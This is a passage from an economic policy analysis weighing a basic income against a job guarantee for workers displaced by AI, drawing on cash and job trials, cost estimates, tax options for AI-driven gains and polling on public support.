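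The results on wellbeing are harder to reconcile. Kasy and Lehner suggest that generous and predictable payments let people make real changes in their lives. Generosity might explain the difference between the trials, since an American recipient's $1,000 had to support a household of three on average, while a German recipient had €1,200 to herself. Predictability can't explain it, because both trials promised a fixed monthly sum for three years.

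The German results may also reflect participants' enthusiasm for basic income. More than two million people applied for the trial, about half of the participants already supported basic income, and the recipients knew they had won one. They may therefore have described their lives more warmly, and disappointed applicants in the control group less warmly. The Americans, by contrast, had mostly answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. The German gains are encouraging, but they were self-reported by a small and unusually keen group.

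### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal is a former factory settlement in Gramatneusiedl, near Vienna. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied it after its textile mill closed and put most families out of work. Jahoda later listed five non-wage benefits of work: structure, contact, status, a shared purpose and regular activity. Most research on these benefits still uses her list.

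In October 2020, the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to the town's long-term unemployed. Residents became eligible after nine months without work and went through a short preparatory phase before starting a job. Nearly everyone who got an offer accepted it.

Kasy and Lehner evaluated the programme in two main ways. One was to match about 60 participants into pairs who were as alike as possible, then draw at random which person in each pair would start first. For a few months, one had a job while the other was still waiting. Matching is important in such a small trial because an ordinary lottery could easily put most of the healthier people in the same group. However, the people who were waiting knew a job was coming, so their mood may have been better than that of unemployed people with nothing to look forward to. If so, the trial understates the job's effect.

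A comparison within the town also can't show whether guaranteed jobs crowd out ordinary ones. Kasy and Lehner therefore compared Gramatneusiedl with a mix of similar Austrian towns, weighted so that its unemployment had followed the same path before the programme began. Once the programme started, long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl nearly disappeared, and short-term unemployment didn't rise in its place. *Welfare for the 21st century* puts the gain at about 555 days of employment per eligible worker over the programme's life, some of it in unsubsidised jobs and self-employment.

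Newly unemployed people left unemployment faster than those in the comparison towns, even though they could have stopped looking and waited a few months for a guaranteed job. Kasy and Lehner think the promise of a job kept people from losing heart after repeated rejections. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single town, and a local event, such as a new warehouse opening nearby, could have produced part of the effect.

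Participants reported more structure in their days, more social contact, and a greater sense of purpose and recognition. Their incomes rose by only €153 a month, at a net public cost of about €220 a month per participant. An extra €153 seems unlikely to explain all those improvements, so the job itself probably accounts for much of them. Still, participants got the job, the money and relief from the pressure to find work all at once, and the trial had no group that got only the money.

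### The same money with and without work

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam and colleagues (2022) compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One group did paid work for about two months, another got the same weekly pay without working, and a third served as a control. Work raised psychosocial wellbeing substantially more than cash did. When offered the chance to continue for a while without pay, 66 percent of the workers were willing.

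This is good evidence against one of Scott Alexander's replies to the advocates of jobs, that unemployed people are unhappy only because they are short of money. The refugees in the cash group had the money too, and it helped them less. But people in a refugee camp have very few ways to fill a day, and most have little prospect of any other job. An accountant in Ohio who has a car and friends nearby, and who could volunteer at the library, would probably gain less from the job than the refugees. Two months is also short enough that the novelty of the work could explain part of the result.

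### Public work and the rest of life

Advocates of public jobs also claim benefits that last for decades. Sperling writes that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. The Corps was a New Deal programme that sent about three million poor young men to camps in the countryside between 1933 and 1942 to plant forests and build parks. Sperling links to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers of how people fare without ordinary paid work. The review took the figure from earlier research on the Corps, whose published version is *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024).

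Aizer and colleagues traced 23,722 men from Colorado and New Mexico through census, Social Security and death records. They couldn't find a suitable group of men who had never joined the Corps, so they compared men who served longer with men who served less. A year of service was associated with 5.2 percent higher lifetime earnings and about one more year of life. The 4.6 percent is their estimate for the average enrollee, who left after about ten months. Sperling's sentence reads as if it compares members of the Corps with everyone else, but nobody has made that comparison.

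Men who stayed longer may have differed from those who left early, for example by being tougher or more desperate. To address this, Aizer and colleagues added controls for family background, health and camp conditions, and looked separately at men whose service ended because the government no longer needed them. The estimate for longevity barely changed. The estimate for earnings is less certain. Their preferred figure is $50 a month, but allowing for unmeasured differences between the men gives a range from $23 to $143.

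How the benefits arose matters even more for displaced professionals. In 1940, men who had served longer were no more likely to have a job and earned no more. But they had grown about an inch taller for each year of service, had a little more schooling, and were more likely to have moved, often to richer and healthier counties. The camps fed, vaccinated and taught undernourished teenagers, and sent $25 of their $30 monthly pay home to their families. A 40-year-old accountant has already stopped growing, so most of these benefits wouldn't carry over to her.

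Later programmes for young people also had mixed effects on earnings. The Job Corps, a training programme modelled on the Conservation Corps, raised earnings by a statistically insignificant 2.3 percent after 20 years. New York City allocates summer jobs for young people by lottery, which allows a cleaner comparison. *The Effects of Youth Employment* (Gelber, Isen and Kessler, 2016) found that winners earned modestly less over the following three years and were no more likely to go to college. But fewer of them went to prison and fewer died, benefits that a government would miss if it judged the programme only by later pay.

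| Where | Who took part | What they received | Comparison | Work and income | Wellbeing and health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | Participation down 4.1 points; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week; own income down $1,800 a year | Better in year one, then no different |
| Germany | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people | Employment down 0.3 points, give or take 5; 1.3 fewer hours a week, not significant | Large gains, some lasting after payments ended |
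| Marienthal, Austria | Long-term unemployed residents, about 60 in the matched pairs | A guaranteed job, from October 2020 | Later starters; similar towns | 555 more days in work per eligible worker; income up €153 a month | Large gains in structure, contact, purpose and recognition |
| Refugee camps, Bangladesh | 745 refugees across three groups | Paid work, or the same money without work, for about two months | Each other and a control group | Equal pay by design | Work helped substantially more than cash |
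| Colorado and New Mexico | 23,722 poor young men, around 1940 | Camp work with food, medical care and classes, for about ten months | Longer against shorter service | Lifetime earnings up 5.2 percent per year served; no early gain | About one more year of life per year served |
| New York City | Young applicants for summer jobs | A summer job | Applicants who lost the lottery | Modestly lower earnings for three years | Fewer deaths, less incarceration |

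### Whether the results would hold for professionals

These participants were poor, very young or long out of work, and some were all three, so none much resembles someone who has lost a career in accounting. The nearest evidence on how cash affects people with other options comes from lottery winners. Chan and colleagues report that in studies from the United States and Sweden, 85 to 89 percent of winners kept working, even though the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. People in rewarding jobs were especially likely to stay. A basic income of $1,000 a month would therefore probably not lead large numbers of professionals to resign.

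Lottery winners, however, have jobs they can keep. Once firms no longer want accountants, it matters much less whether cash leads accountants to work an hour or two less. The American result would still matter only if other employers, such as nursing homes, were short of staff and displaced professionals could do the work.

All the large payments were also temporary. A 30-year-old who knows her money will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, and might behave differently if the payments were for life. The lottery studies suggest the difference may be modest, since winners spend about 11 percent of their windfall on extra free time over their lifetimes. American recipients gave up about 16 cents of their own earnings for each dollar they received.

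The best evidence on people with settled jobs comes from plant closures. In a Danish study included in Chan and colleagues' review, workers who lost their jobs in closures had a 79 percent higher death rate that year and an 11 percent higher rate 20 years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so an income to fall back on evidently doesn't prevent all the harm, but it does seem to prevent a lot of it. After closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, and within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.

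It is unclear how much of the remaining harm a public job would undo. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, structure and a collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. A guaranteed job helping with school budgets would give the accountant structure and a purpose. It probably wouldn't give her status, because it would pay $15 an hour and she used to earn $80,000 a year, and she might even see it as confirmation of how far she has fallen.

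Nearly everyone offered a job in Marienthal took it, but they had been out of work for at least nine months, so their choice is a poor guide to what she would do in her first month. Citizens of the Gulf states have long prized government jobs, and many young people there would rather stay unemployed until one opens up than work for a private firm. But those jobs paid more than private ones and required less work. Public work can have high status if the jobs are good enough, but guaranteed jobs at a living wage may not be.

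None of the trials took place while jobs were vanishing across the economy. Wages for low-paid Americans were rising fast during the OpenResearch trial, so people who took longer to look for work could expect to find some. The German trial's 107 recipients were too few to affect wages or hiring in a country of more than 80 million. Those in Marienthal who moved on to unsubsidised jobs could do so because employers were hiring. The young men of the Conservation Corps did face a collapse, with youth unemployment between 25 and 60 percent, but they later entered a war economy that was short of workers. Even so, Aizer and colleagues estimate that the programme may not have made up for their losses from the Depression.

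### If joblessness became common

Part of the harm of unemployment comes from what other people think of it. In a German study, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and began to count as retired, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner is also out of work, or when many people in the same region are. If half the people on the accountant's street had lost office jobs, she might feel much less ashamed of having lost hers, and the non-wage benefits of a guaranteed job would shrink.

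A government shouldn't count on this. Office work could stop paying while nurses and electricians carried on as before, and Chan and colleagues expect the stigma to survive when only some people lose their jobs. High local unemployment also worsens the effect of job loss on mortality, even if it eases the shame. In 1930s Marienthal, where unemployment was normal, Jahoda and her colleagues described a resigned community in which library loans fell by about half, even though people had all day to read.

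The people of Marienthal were also desperately poor. A place where hardly anyone works and everyone has enough would be different, and the closest thing to it today is probably a retirement community. In American surveys, more than 90 percent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. But 20 to 30 percent of retirees feel that they were forced out, and their wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed. Displaced professionals would also have been forced out, so at least for the first generation, this weakens Korinek and Juelfs's hope that humanity could simply retire. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern among mothers. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, worse than those who had to work but would have preferred to stay at home.

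Volunteering is a cheaper way to replace some of what a job provides. Chan and colleagues report that older adults benefit from volunteering as little as one hour a week, and benefit more beyond two hours. Healthier and more sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain some of the difference. But if volunteering causes even part of it, a guaranteed job of 10 or 20 hours a week might do nearly as much for people as a full-time one.

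### A trial that could decide the matter

A decisive trial would repeat the refugee experiment with professionals who had lost office jobs and gone six months without finding comparable work. It would divide them at random into four groups. One would get a guaranteed job at $31,200 a year, another the same sum in cash, and a third a choice between the two. The fourth would keep whatever help the state already provides. The group with a choice matters because people fare much better when they have chosen their situation, and because its members' decisions would show who wants which policy.

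Each group would have to be far larger than the German one. For the usual standard, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies between people, and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. A difference in life satisfaction of a tenth of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. That is small, but a government might still pay for it. Detecting it takes 1,600 people per group. The same number would be enough to detect a change as large as the American one in the share of time people spend employed, if that share has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

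The four groups total 6,400 people. Paying three of the groups $31,200 per person a year for three years would cost about $450 million, before supervision costs and any savings on benefits. That is expensive for an experiment but tiny compared with the cost of the programmes it would inform.

The researchers should measure life satisfaction and day-to-day mood separately, because unemployed people often feel about as good as workers from hour to hour but rate their lives much worse. They would also need health records, the hours and earnings of everyone in the household, and a record of who left the guaranteed job and why. They should follow people for several years after the payments end, because the benefits of the Conservation Corps didn't show up in early earnings. Recruiting a new group each year, in regions with different levels of joblessness, would show whether the value of a job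 falls as joblessness spreads.

If the job group ended up no happier or healthier than the cash group, there would be little reason to tie the income to a job for the worker's own good. If the job helped only people who had been out of work for years, that would support Kasy and Lehner's plan to combine the two policies.

Assigning individuals at random can't reveal crowding out or changes in local wages. To measure those effects, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns, about a hundred of them, each like Marienthal. Neighbours share a labour market, so each extra participant in a town adds less new information. The number of participants needed per group therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of participants per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between towns. With 80 participants per town and *ρ* at 0.02, the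 factor is about 2.6, which means roughly 52 towns in each group. The researchers would then track employment among all residents of each town, including those who never asked for a guaranteed job.

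## Pricing the two routes

A government that wants to compare the cost of a basic income with that of a job guarantee has to correct both headline figures first. The figure for a basic income includes money that most people would pay back in tax, and the figure for a job guarantee depends on a guess about how many people would ask for a job.

### What a basic income costs

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment multiplied by the number of people who get it. The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, price a payment of $15,000 a year to every person, including children. It would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest, and the payment would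 still be slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone.

The net transfer is the amount that moves from people who lose on balance to people who gain. To see how far it can fall below the gross bill, suppose a country of 270 million adults, in five equal groups, pays for the basic income with a flat tax on all income. The average income is $60,000, so a basic income of $12,000 requires a tax rate of 12,000 / 60,000, or 20 percent.

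| Income before the policy | Basic income | Extra tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | +$11,000 |
| $25,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
| $45,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| $75,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | −$3,000 |
| $150,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

Each group has 54 million people, so the gains add up to $1.13 trillion, about a third of the gross bill. In general, someone with income *y* gains

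*B* × (1 − *y* / *a*)

where *B* is the basic income and *a* is the average income.

The gross cost still matters because it sets the tax rate. Everyone in this country keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn, including people who gain overall. The cash trials can't show how people would respond to the higher tax rate, because outside funders paid for the trials and recipients' tax rates didn't go up.

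Suppose the people on $75,000 are professionals and AI cuts their incomes to $25,000. The richest group, who own the machines, gain the $50,000 each professional loses. The average income doesn't change, so the gross bill and the tax rate stay the same. But the net transfer rises to $1.51 trillion, and the richest group now pays all of it. The professionals get help without applying for anything. This works only if the government can tax the owners' new income at the same 20 percent, which is far from certain.

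A government could reduce the cost of a basic income by scrapping other benefits, but some people who now receive them would lose out. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that, compared with existing programmes, a basic income sends much more of the money to childless adults who are neither elderly nor disabled, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones.

### What a guaranteed job costs

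Rep. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced her resolution for a federal job guarantee in September (*With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). It calls for locally administered jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Her earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 145* (2021), asked the House to recognise that the federal government has a duty to create a job guarantee. A House resolution states a position and spends no money, so the cost of the guarantee has to be estimated separately.

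Tcherneva, in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Job Guarantee*, gives ratios that make this easy. Benefits add 20 percent to wages, and administration and materials add 25 percent to the total of wages and benefits. The cost of one job is therefore

*C* = *w* × *h* × 1.20 × 1.25

where *w* is the hourly wage and *h* is the number of hours a year. The whole job costs one and a half times the wage.

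| Full-time, 2,080 hours a year | $15 an hour | $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $31,200 | $52,000 |
| Wages and benefits | $37,440 | $62,400 |
| Wages, benefits, administration and materials | $46,800 | $78,000 |
| One million participants | $47 billion | $78 billion |
| Five million participants | $234 billion | $390 billion |
| Twenty million participants | $936 billion | $1.56 trillion |

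Tcherneva sets the 25 percent as a budget limit and expects the towns and nonprofits that run the projects to pay anything above it. Many small nonprofits couldn't afford to. If supervision, premises and equipment came to 50 percent of labour cost, each $25-an-hour job would cost $93,600 a year.

Her estimate of the total also looks low. She expects 11 to 16 million participants at $15 an hour, and puts direct spending at 1.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP. But her ratios give $515 billion to $749 billion if everyone works full-time, or about 2.6 to 3.7 percent of GDP, which was then $20 trillion. Her estimate presumably allows for part-time work and for the growth of up to $560 billion a year in a colleague's simulation of the programme.

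Tcherneva estimates a net cost of 0.8 to 2 percent of GDP after subtracting savings on unemployment insurance, Medicaid and tax credits for low earners. She expects further savings that the estimate leaves out, such as $35,000 a year for each person kept out of prison. These offsets would probably be smaller for displaced professionals, few of whom would otherwise be on Medicaid for long or in prison. In the simulation, the programme also creates up to four million private jobs because participants spend their wages. If AI can do much of the work of meeting that demand, firms will hire fewer people.

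The largest uncertainty is how many people would sign up. The median American wage was a little under $24 an hour in 2024, so a guarantee at $25 would offer a pay rise to about half of all workers, whether or not AI had affected their jobs. Some employers would match the offer and pass the cost on to customers, while others would lose staff to the programme. Twenty million participants is therefore possible even without a collapse in white-collar work, and a government that budgeted only for displaced professionals could spend several times what it planned.

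### When a job is worth its extra cost

A fair comparison gives the same person either the job or cash equal to its pay and benefits, which is $62,400 a year at Pressley's wage. Paying that much to every adult would cost $16.8 trillion a year, over half of GDP. The cash therefore has to go only to displaced people, something like unemployment insurance that never runs out.

The job costs the government $15,600 more than the cash, all of it for administration and materials. Wages and benefits drop out of the comparison because the government pays them either way. Let *q* be the value of what she produces, *n* the non-wage benefits to her, *e* any gains to other people beyond the output itself, such as less strain on her family, and *f* the value of the time she gives up. The job is the better choice if

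*q* + *n* + *e* − *f* > $15,600

The value of her time depends on what she would otherwise have done with it. Besides leisure, she might have looked after a parent or kept a few private clients.

Suppose the accountant helps elderly people in their homes, and the town values a year of this work at $30,000. She would pay $8,000 for the structure and company, and other people gain $2,000. She values her time at $10 an hour, or $20,800 for the year. Subtracting that from the benefits leaves $19,200, so the job beats cash by $3,600. These values are invented, and somewhat higher overheads would erase the margin.

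If her job is make-work, its output is worth nothing, she gets perhaps $4,000 of benefit from a routine she knows is pointless, and nobody else gains. The total is −$16,800, which is $32,400 short of the break-even point. Make-work still falls far short if her time is valued at only $3 an hour because she is lonely and bored at home.

Useful work can also turn into make-work as software improves, for example if a $50-a-year program can keep a school's accounts as well as she does. The value of a guaranteed job has to come from things machines can't do as cheaply.

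The rule is simpler if a worker can choose between the job and the same amount of cash. She will take the job only if its non-wage benefits are worth more to her than her time. Each job taken is therefore worthwhile as long as its output and gains to others exceed $15,600 a year, or $7.50 an hour. Care work can probably exceed that, at least when the people doing it are reasonably good at it. A guarantee with no cash alternative lacks this safeguard, because people may take the job just to pay the rent.

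Part-time jobs can also do better than full-time ones. Halving the hours halves the extra cost to $7,800 and the value of her time to $10,400. If working half a week still gives her most of the non-wage benefits, as the evidence on volunteering tentatively suggests, each hour of work needs to produce less for the job to be worthwhile.

The rule so far counts the cost of a dollar of public money as one dollar. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising a dollar does 30 cents of damage this way, the extra cost of the full-time job rises to $20,280, and cash would be slightly better value than the care job in the example.

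### How many people lose their pay, and how much

A basic income costs the same whether AI displaces a thousand people or 20 million, but a job guarantee costs more with each participant. At $78,000 a job, the guarantee costs less than the gross cost of a $12,000 basic income until it has about 41 million participants. If the comparison is instead with the basic income's net transfer, which is $1.13 trillion in the invented country, that threshold falls to about 14.5 million.

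If five million professionals are displaced, a job guarantee is a much more direct way to help them than a basic income. It would cost $390 billion, 80 percent of which would go to participants as pay and benefits. A basic income would send those five million people only $60 billion, about 5 percent of the net transfer. The rest would help other people on low incomes, but a government trying to help displaced professionals would be paying for much more than that.

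With 20 million people displaced, the case for cash is stronger. Jobs cost $6.2 billion more than cash of equal value for 400,000 people, and $312 billion more for 20 million. A sensible programme would fill its most useful jobs first, so each additional participant would tend to produce less. The non-wage benefits might also shrink if joblessness became common enough to lose its stigma. A government could then offer only the jobs that pass the break-even rule and pay cash to everyone else.

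Neither policy would restore a professional salary. A manager who earned $120,000 would get 10 percent of her old pay from the basic income, or 43 percent from the $25-an-hour job. The two together would pay $64,000, which may not cover a mortgage she took out on her old salary. A shop assistant who earned $30,000 would get a raise of more than 70 percent from the guaranteed job.

Existing insurance does little to close the gap. American unemployment insurance pays about half of the old wage, up to a cap, and usually for 26 weeks. Until 2022, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. If the manager took the guaranteed job and received half the difference with no cap, she would get another $34,000, for a total of $86,000. Doing this for five million people like her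 would add $170 billion a year. She would also receive more than a colleague in the same guaranteed job, only because she used to earn more. Dynan and colleagues suggest that workers could fund such insurance through a tax on their wages. This would make it easier to defend, but the tax would raise less as white-collar wages fell.

### A cheaper combination, and the problem of scale

A government can pay a lower wage for a guaranteed job if participants also get a basic income. *Basic Income and a Public Job Offer* (FitzRoy and Jin, 2017) sets out such a scheme for Britain. Every adult would get £6,000 a year, and local authorities would offer full-time work at £12,000, deliberately less than the £16,000 a full-time minimum-wage job would pay. A basic tax rate of 33.3 percent would apply to all of this income, with no tax-free allowance.

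A single person in a public job would end up with £12,000 after tax, above the poverty line of £10,080. Someone in a minimum-wage job would have about £14,650, so they would still have a reason to prefer ordinary work. Two million full-time public jobs would cost £16 billion in wages after tax, plus administration. In a German version, with a basic income of €6,000 and jobs paying €12,000, wages for three million people would cost €36 billion.

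FitzRoy and Jin call this a job offer, because managers could suspend people who don't turn up or cut their pay. They can accept that because the basic income would still support anyone who lost the job. They calculate that Britain could pay everyone below pension age a basic income of £4,000 after tax by ending the tax-free allowance and replacing existing cash benefits, with about £20 billion left over. But their calculation counts housing and disability payments among the benefits replaced, and they want to keep the part of these that exceeds the basic income, which could easily use up the £20 billion.

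In American terms, a $12,000 basic income and a $15 job would give a full-time participant $43,200 before tax. Each job would cost $46,800 instead of $78,000, which would save $156 billion a year on five million participants, though the government would also have to pay for the basic income. A possibly larger advantage of the lower wage is that far fewer people would leave existing jobs for one that pays $15, since they would keep the basic income if they stayed.

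Lower wages don't make 20 million jobs easier to organise. *Guaranteed Jobs* (Kim, 2018), an essay for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, objects to job guarantees mainly because of their scale. The leading plan at the time would have spent $543 billion a year on 10.7 million jobs, or $50,747 each, when unemployment was at its lowest in nearly 20 years. It would have employed nearly five times as many people as the whole federal government. In a slump as deep as the one in 2010, Kim expected the cost to double to more than $1 trillion, squeezing out spending on schools, health care and people who can't work.

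Kim also argues that many applicants would need childcare, transport, training or treatment before they could do a job well, none of which is included in the price. Of 1.59 million people in 2017 who wanted work but had stopped looking, fewer than a third gave poor job prospects as the reason. Her objection is strong for the people she had in mind, but weaker for most displaced professionals, who were working until recently and would need less of that support. An accountant would still need retraining to work as a carer.

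The objection to size is harder to answer. Dynan and colleagues note that the Works Progress Administration, the largest New Deal jobs programme, employed about three million people out of a labour force of about 50 million. The same share today would be about ten million. Five million jobs would be within that precedent, but 20 million would be twice it. Road work in the 1930s also needed less equipment and training than construction does now.

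### Who pays when wages shrink

Both policies would need the most money just as a large source of tax revenue was shrinking. The manager's $120,000 salary brought in about $31,000 in federal tax if her household paid 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for the richest fifth. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15 percent of income that AI shifts to the owners of capital. If her whole salary becomes capital income, the government collects $18,000, which is $13,000 less than before, and also has to find $78,000 for a guaranteed job.

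The 15 percent is an average of two tax rates, lowered to allow for tax evasion. The first rate applies to new investment that earns just enough to be worth making. Tax takes only about 6 percent of the return on new equipment and about 21 percent of the return on new buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent for the two together. The second rate, 28 percent, applies to profits from older assets and to unusually high profits. These profits face the 21 percent corporate tax, and shareholders then pay an effective 9 percent on what remains, because they can put off selling shares or leave them to their heirs. Applying each rate to half the income gives an average of 19 percent, which the allowance for evasion lowers to 15.

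Only the last of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues consider uses this low rate, and it cancels nearly half of the fiscal benefit of faster growth. In the other three, AI makes GDP 16 percent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. In the first scenario, everyone's income rises by the same proportion, and federal debt ends up below the official forecast by 39 percent of GDP. In the second, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, and debt ends up below the forecast by 49 percent of GDP. The third adds job losses for 2 percent of workers, with roughly the same result for debt.

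In the fourth scenario, much faster growth makes GDP 35 percent larger after 30 years, but 6 percent of workers lose their jobs for good and all the gains go to owners of capital. Debt still rises from 101 percent of GDP to about 126 percent, which is again 49 percentage points below the official forecast of 175 percent. If workers in the richest fifth had shared the gains, debt would have been 94 points below the forecast. Much of the improvement depends on letting benefits and public services fall behind incomes, which voters might not accept.

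As a rough calculation, if today's economy of about $32 trillion were 35 percent larger, as in the scenario, it would produce another $11.2 trillion a year. Taxing that at 15 percent would raise $1.7 trillion. Guaranteed jobs for six percent of the labour force, about ten million people, would cost $780 billion. The revenue could cover that, but only about half the gross cost of a basic income, and spending it would give up the improvement in debt. A fast collapse in white-collar pay would be harder to fund, because the government would need the money years before most of the growth.

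In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) find a similar timing problem in a model where one company controls AI. Early on, the company's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces, so taxing those profits can't fully compensate them, and the government also has to tax people whose wages are rising because they build AI, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, the profits alone are large enough to cover the losses. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on people who gain from AI can fall again as the economy grows, but giving everyone an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising. The model assumes that taxing wages doesn't make anybody work less, so it probably makes compensation look easier than it would be.

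The best tax depends on who ends up with the $120,000 that the manager's firm no longer pays her. The firm's shareholders may keep it, or the company that sells the AI may charge most of it in fees. The owners of scarce chips and data centres could take a large share. If competition is strong, the firm's customers get it through lower prices.

Leicht and Ball favour a higher and more uniform corporate income tax because nobody yet knows which of these will happen. Most of the gains will probably go to corporations, and this tax reaches them without the government having to guess which corporations those will be. The law and the tax offices already exist, and decades of research have gone into stopping firms from hiding profits or moving them abroad.

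Leicht and Ball reject a token tax, which would charge for each word fragment that AI models read and write. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal for such a tax, which would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Leicht and Ball object that the heaviest users of AI aren't necessarily the ones profiting from it. An old firm might buy many tokens to help its staff keep up with a rival that has hardly any employees, and it would then owe more tax than the rival. They also oppose government stakes in AI companies, since other firms may capture most of the value.

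*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), supports their doubts about token taxes for a different reason. In their model, production needs both thinking, by people or AI, and physical capital such as chips and robots. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, thinking becomes abundant, and the income goes to whoever owns the scarcer physical capital. A token tax might reduce inequality at first, but the share of income it applies to shrinks towards zero. A tax on capital has a lasting effect, provided the basic income it funds rises with capital income.

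A corporate tax is only partly a tax on capital in this sense. Companies can deduct much of what they spend on new equipment, so the ordinary returns on that equipment are taxed very little. Raising the headline rate would barely change that, though it would still collect from unusually high profits. If AI's gains come mainly as ordinary returns on an enormous stock of chips and robots, the government would also have to narrow those deductions or tax shareholders more heavily, which could drive investment abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* stresses that countries would need to coordinate to prevent this.

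A consumption tax avoids some of that risk, because it applies when people spend money rather than when firms invest it. It also taxes gains that customers receive through lower prices, since they will spend the savings on something else. Growiec and colleagues think the tax would suit the transition, but warn that it would fail if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. A basic income largely answers the usual objection that the tax falls hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they have. At a rate of 20 percent, someone who spends $25,000 before tax pays $5,000 in tax and receives $12,000 in basic income. A job guarantee funded the same way would give nothing back to a low-paid worker who stayed in her old job.

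Leicht and Ball oppose consumption taxes because shoppers would see the tax on every bill at a time when many would be worried about their jobs. They argue that a higher corporate tax would instead show voters that the winners from AI were paying their share. They accept that economists may have good technical reasons to prefer consumption taxes.

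## Finding out which route the public would accept

Most people choose jobs over cash when they have to pick one. Supporters of paying people through work, among them Sperling and Leicht and Ball, go further and argue that voters reject cash. But recent polls that ask about a basic income by itself mostly find more people for it than against it, and most unemployed people in an Austrian survey wanted both jobs and cash.

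### What unemployed Austrians want

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) compares the two policies among people who might use them. Interviewers dialled random Austrian numbers between May and July 2021 and questioned 1,215 people who were out of work. About 17 percent of the eligible people they reached took part.

Each respondent heard about both policies, in random order. The guaranteed job was voluntary non-profit work in the local area, open to anyone unemployed for over a year. The basic income would go to everyone but replace existing social benefits. Both paid the same amount, randomly set at €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month after tax. The lowest amount was about the average unemployment benefit, the middle one was at the 10th percentile of Austrian pay, and the highest was at the 33rd.

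| Monthly payment | For a job guarantee | For a basic income | For both | Against both | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 60% | 8% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 70% | 8% | 84% |

At every payment level, a majority supports the basic income, but support for the job guarantee is 20 to 25 points higher. Hardly anyone supports the basic income and opposes the guarantee.

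The gap doesn't measure how much people value work for its own sake. The basic income would have ended all other benefits, so at €1,000 it would have left the average respondent about as well off as she already was. The guaranteed job would have added an option without taking anything away, and neither question mentioned taxes.

Some people who support a guarantee would not want the job themselves. At €1,000, half of supporters would have turned it down, compared with about 7 percent at €2,000. Willingness rose most between €1,000 and €1,500, where the job starts to pay clearly more than benefits, though three pay levels are too few to locate the threshold exactly. In an American state with a high cap on benefits, the accountant's unemployment insurance would pay about $770 a week, against $600 from a guaranteed job at $15 an hour. She would probably refuse the job until her insurance ran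 out.

Even then, she might refuse because of her profession. The best predictors of unwillingness were a prestigious last occupation and high benefits, which depend on past earnings. These are only correlations, but they suggest that displaced professionals may turn down guaranteed jobs. People who had been unemployed for longer were also less willing, which is a problem for Kasy and Lehner's plan to aim guaranteed jobs at them. Lehner notes that people who don't want such jobs may stay unemployed for longer, rather than long unemployment making them unwilling. But in Marienthal, where the jobs were real, nearly everyone accepted.

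The people who opposed both policies even at the two higher payments were better off than the rest. They were healthier, had held more prestigious jobs and received about €1,048 a month in benefits, compared with €899 for those who supported both. This group had only 61 people, so the comparison is rough.

### What voters say

Voters in general also lean towards jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that majorities of both Harris and Trump voters would prioritise new jobs over direct payments. Blue Rose tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, and ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises it for leading with alarming results and testing an advert that says AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. Neither criticism weakens the comparison of jobs with cash much. A bigger problem is that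 Blue Rose compared "good-paying jobs" with only enough money for "basic needs".

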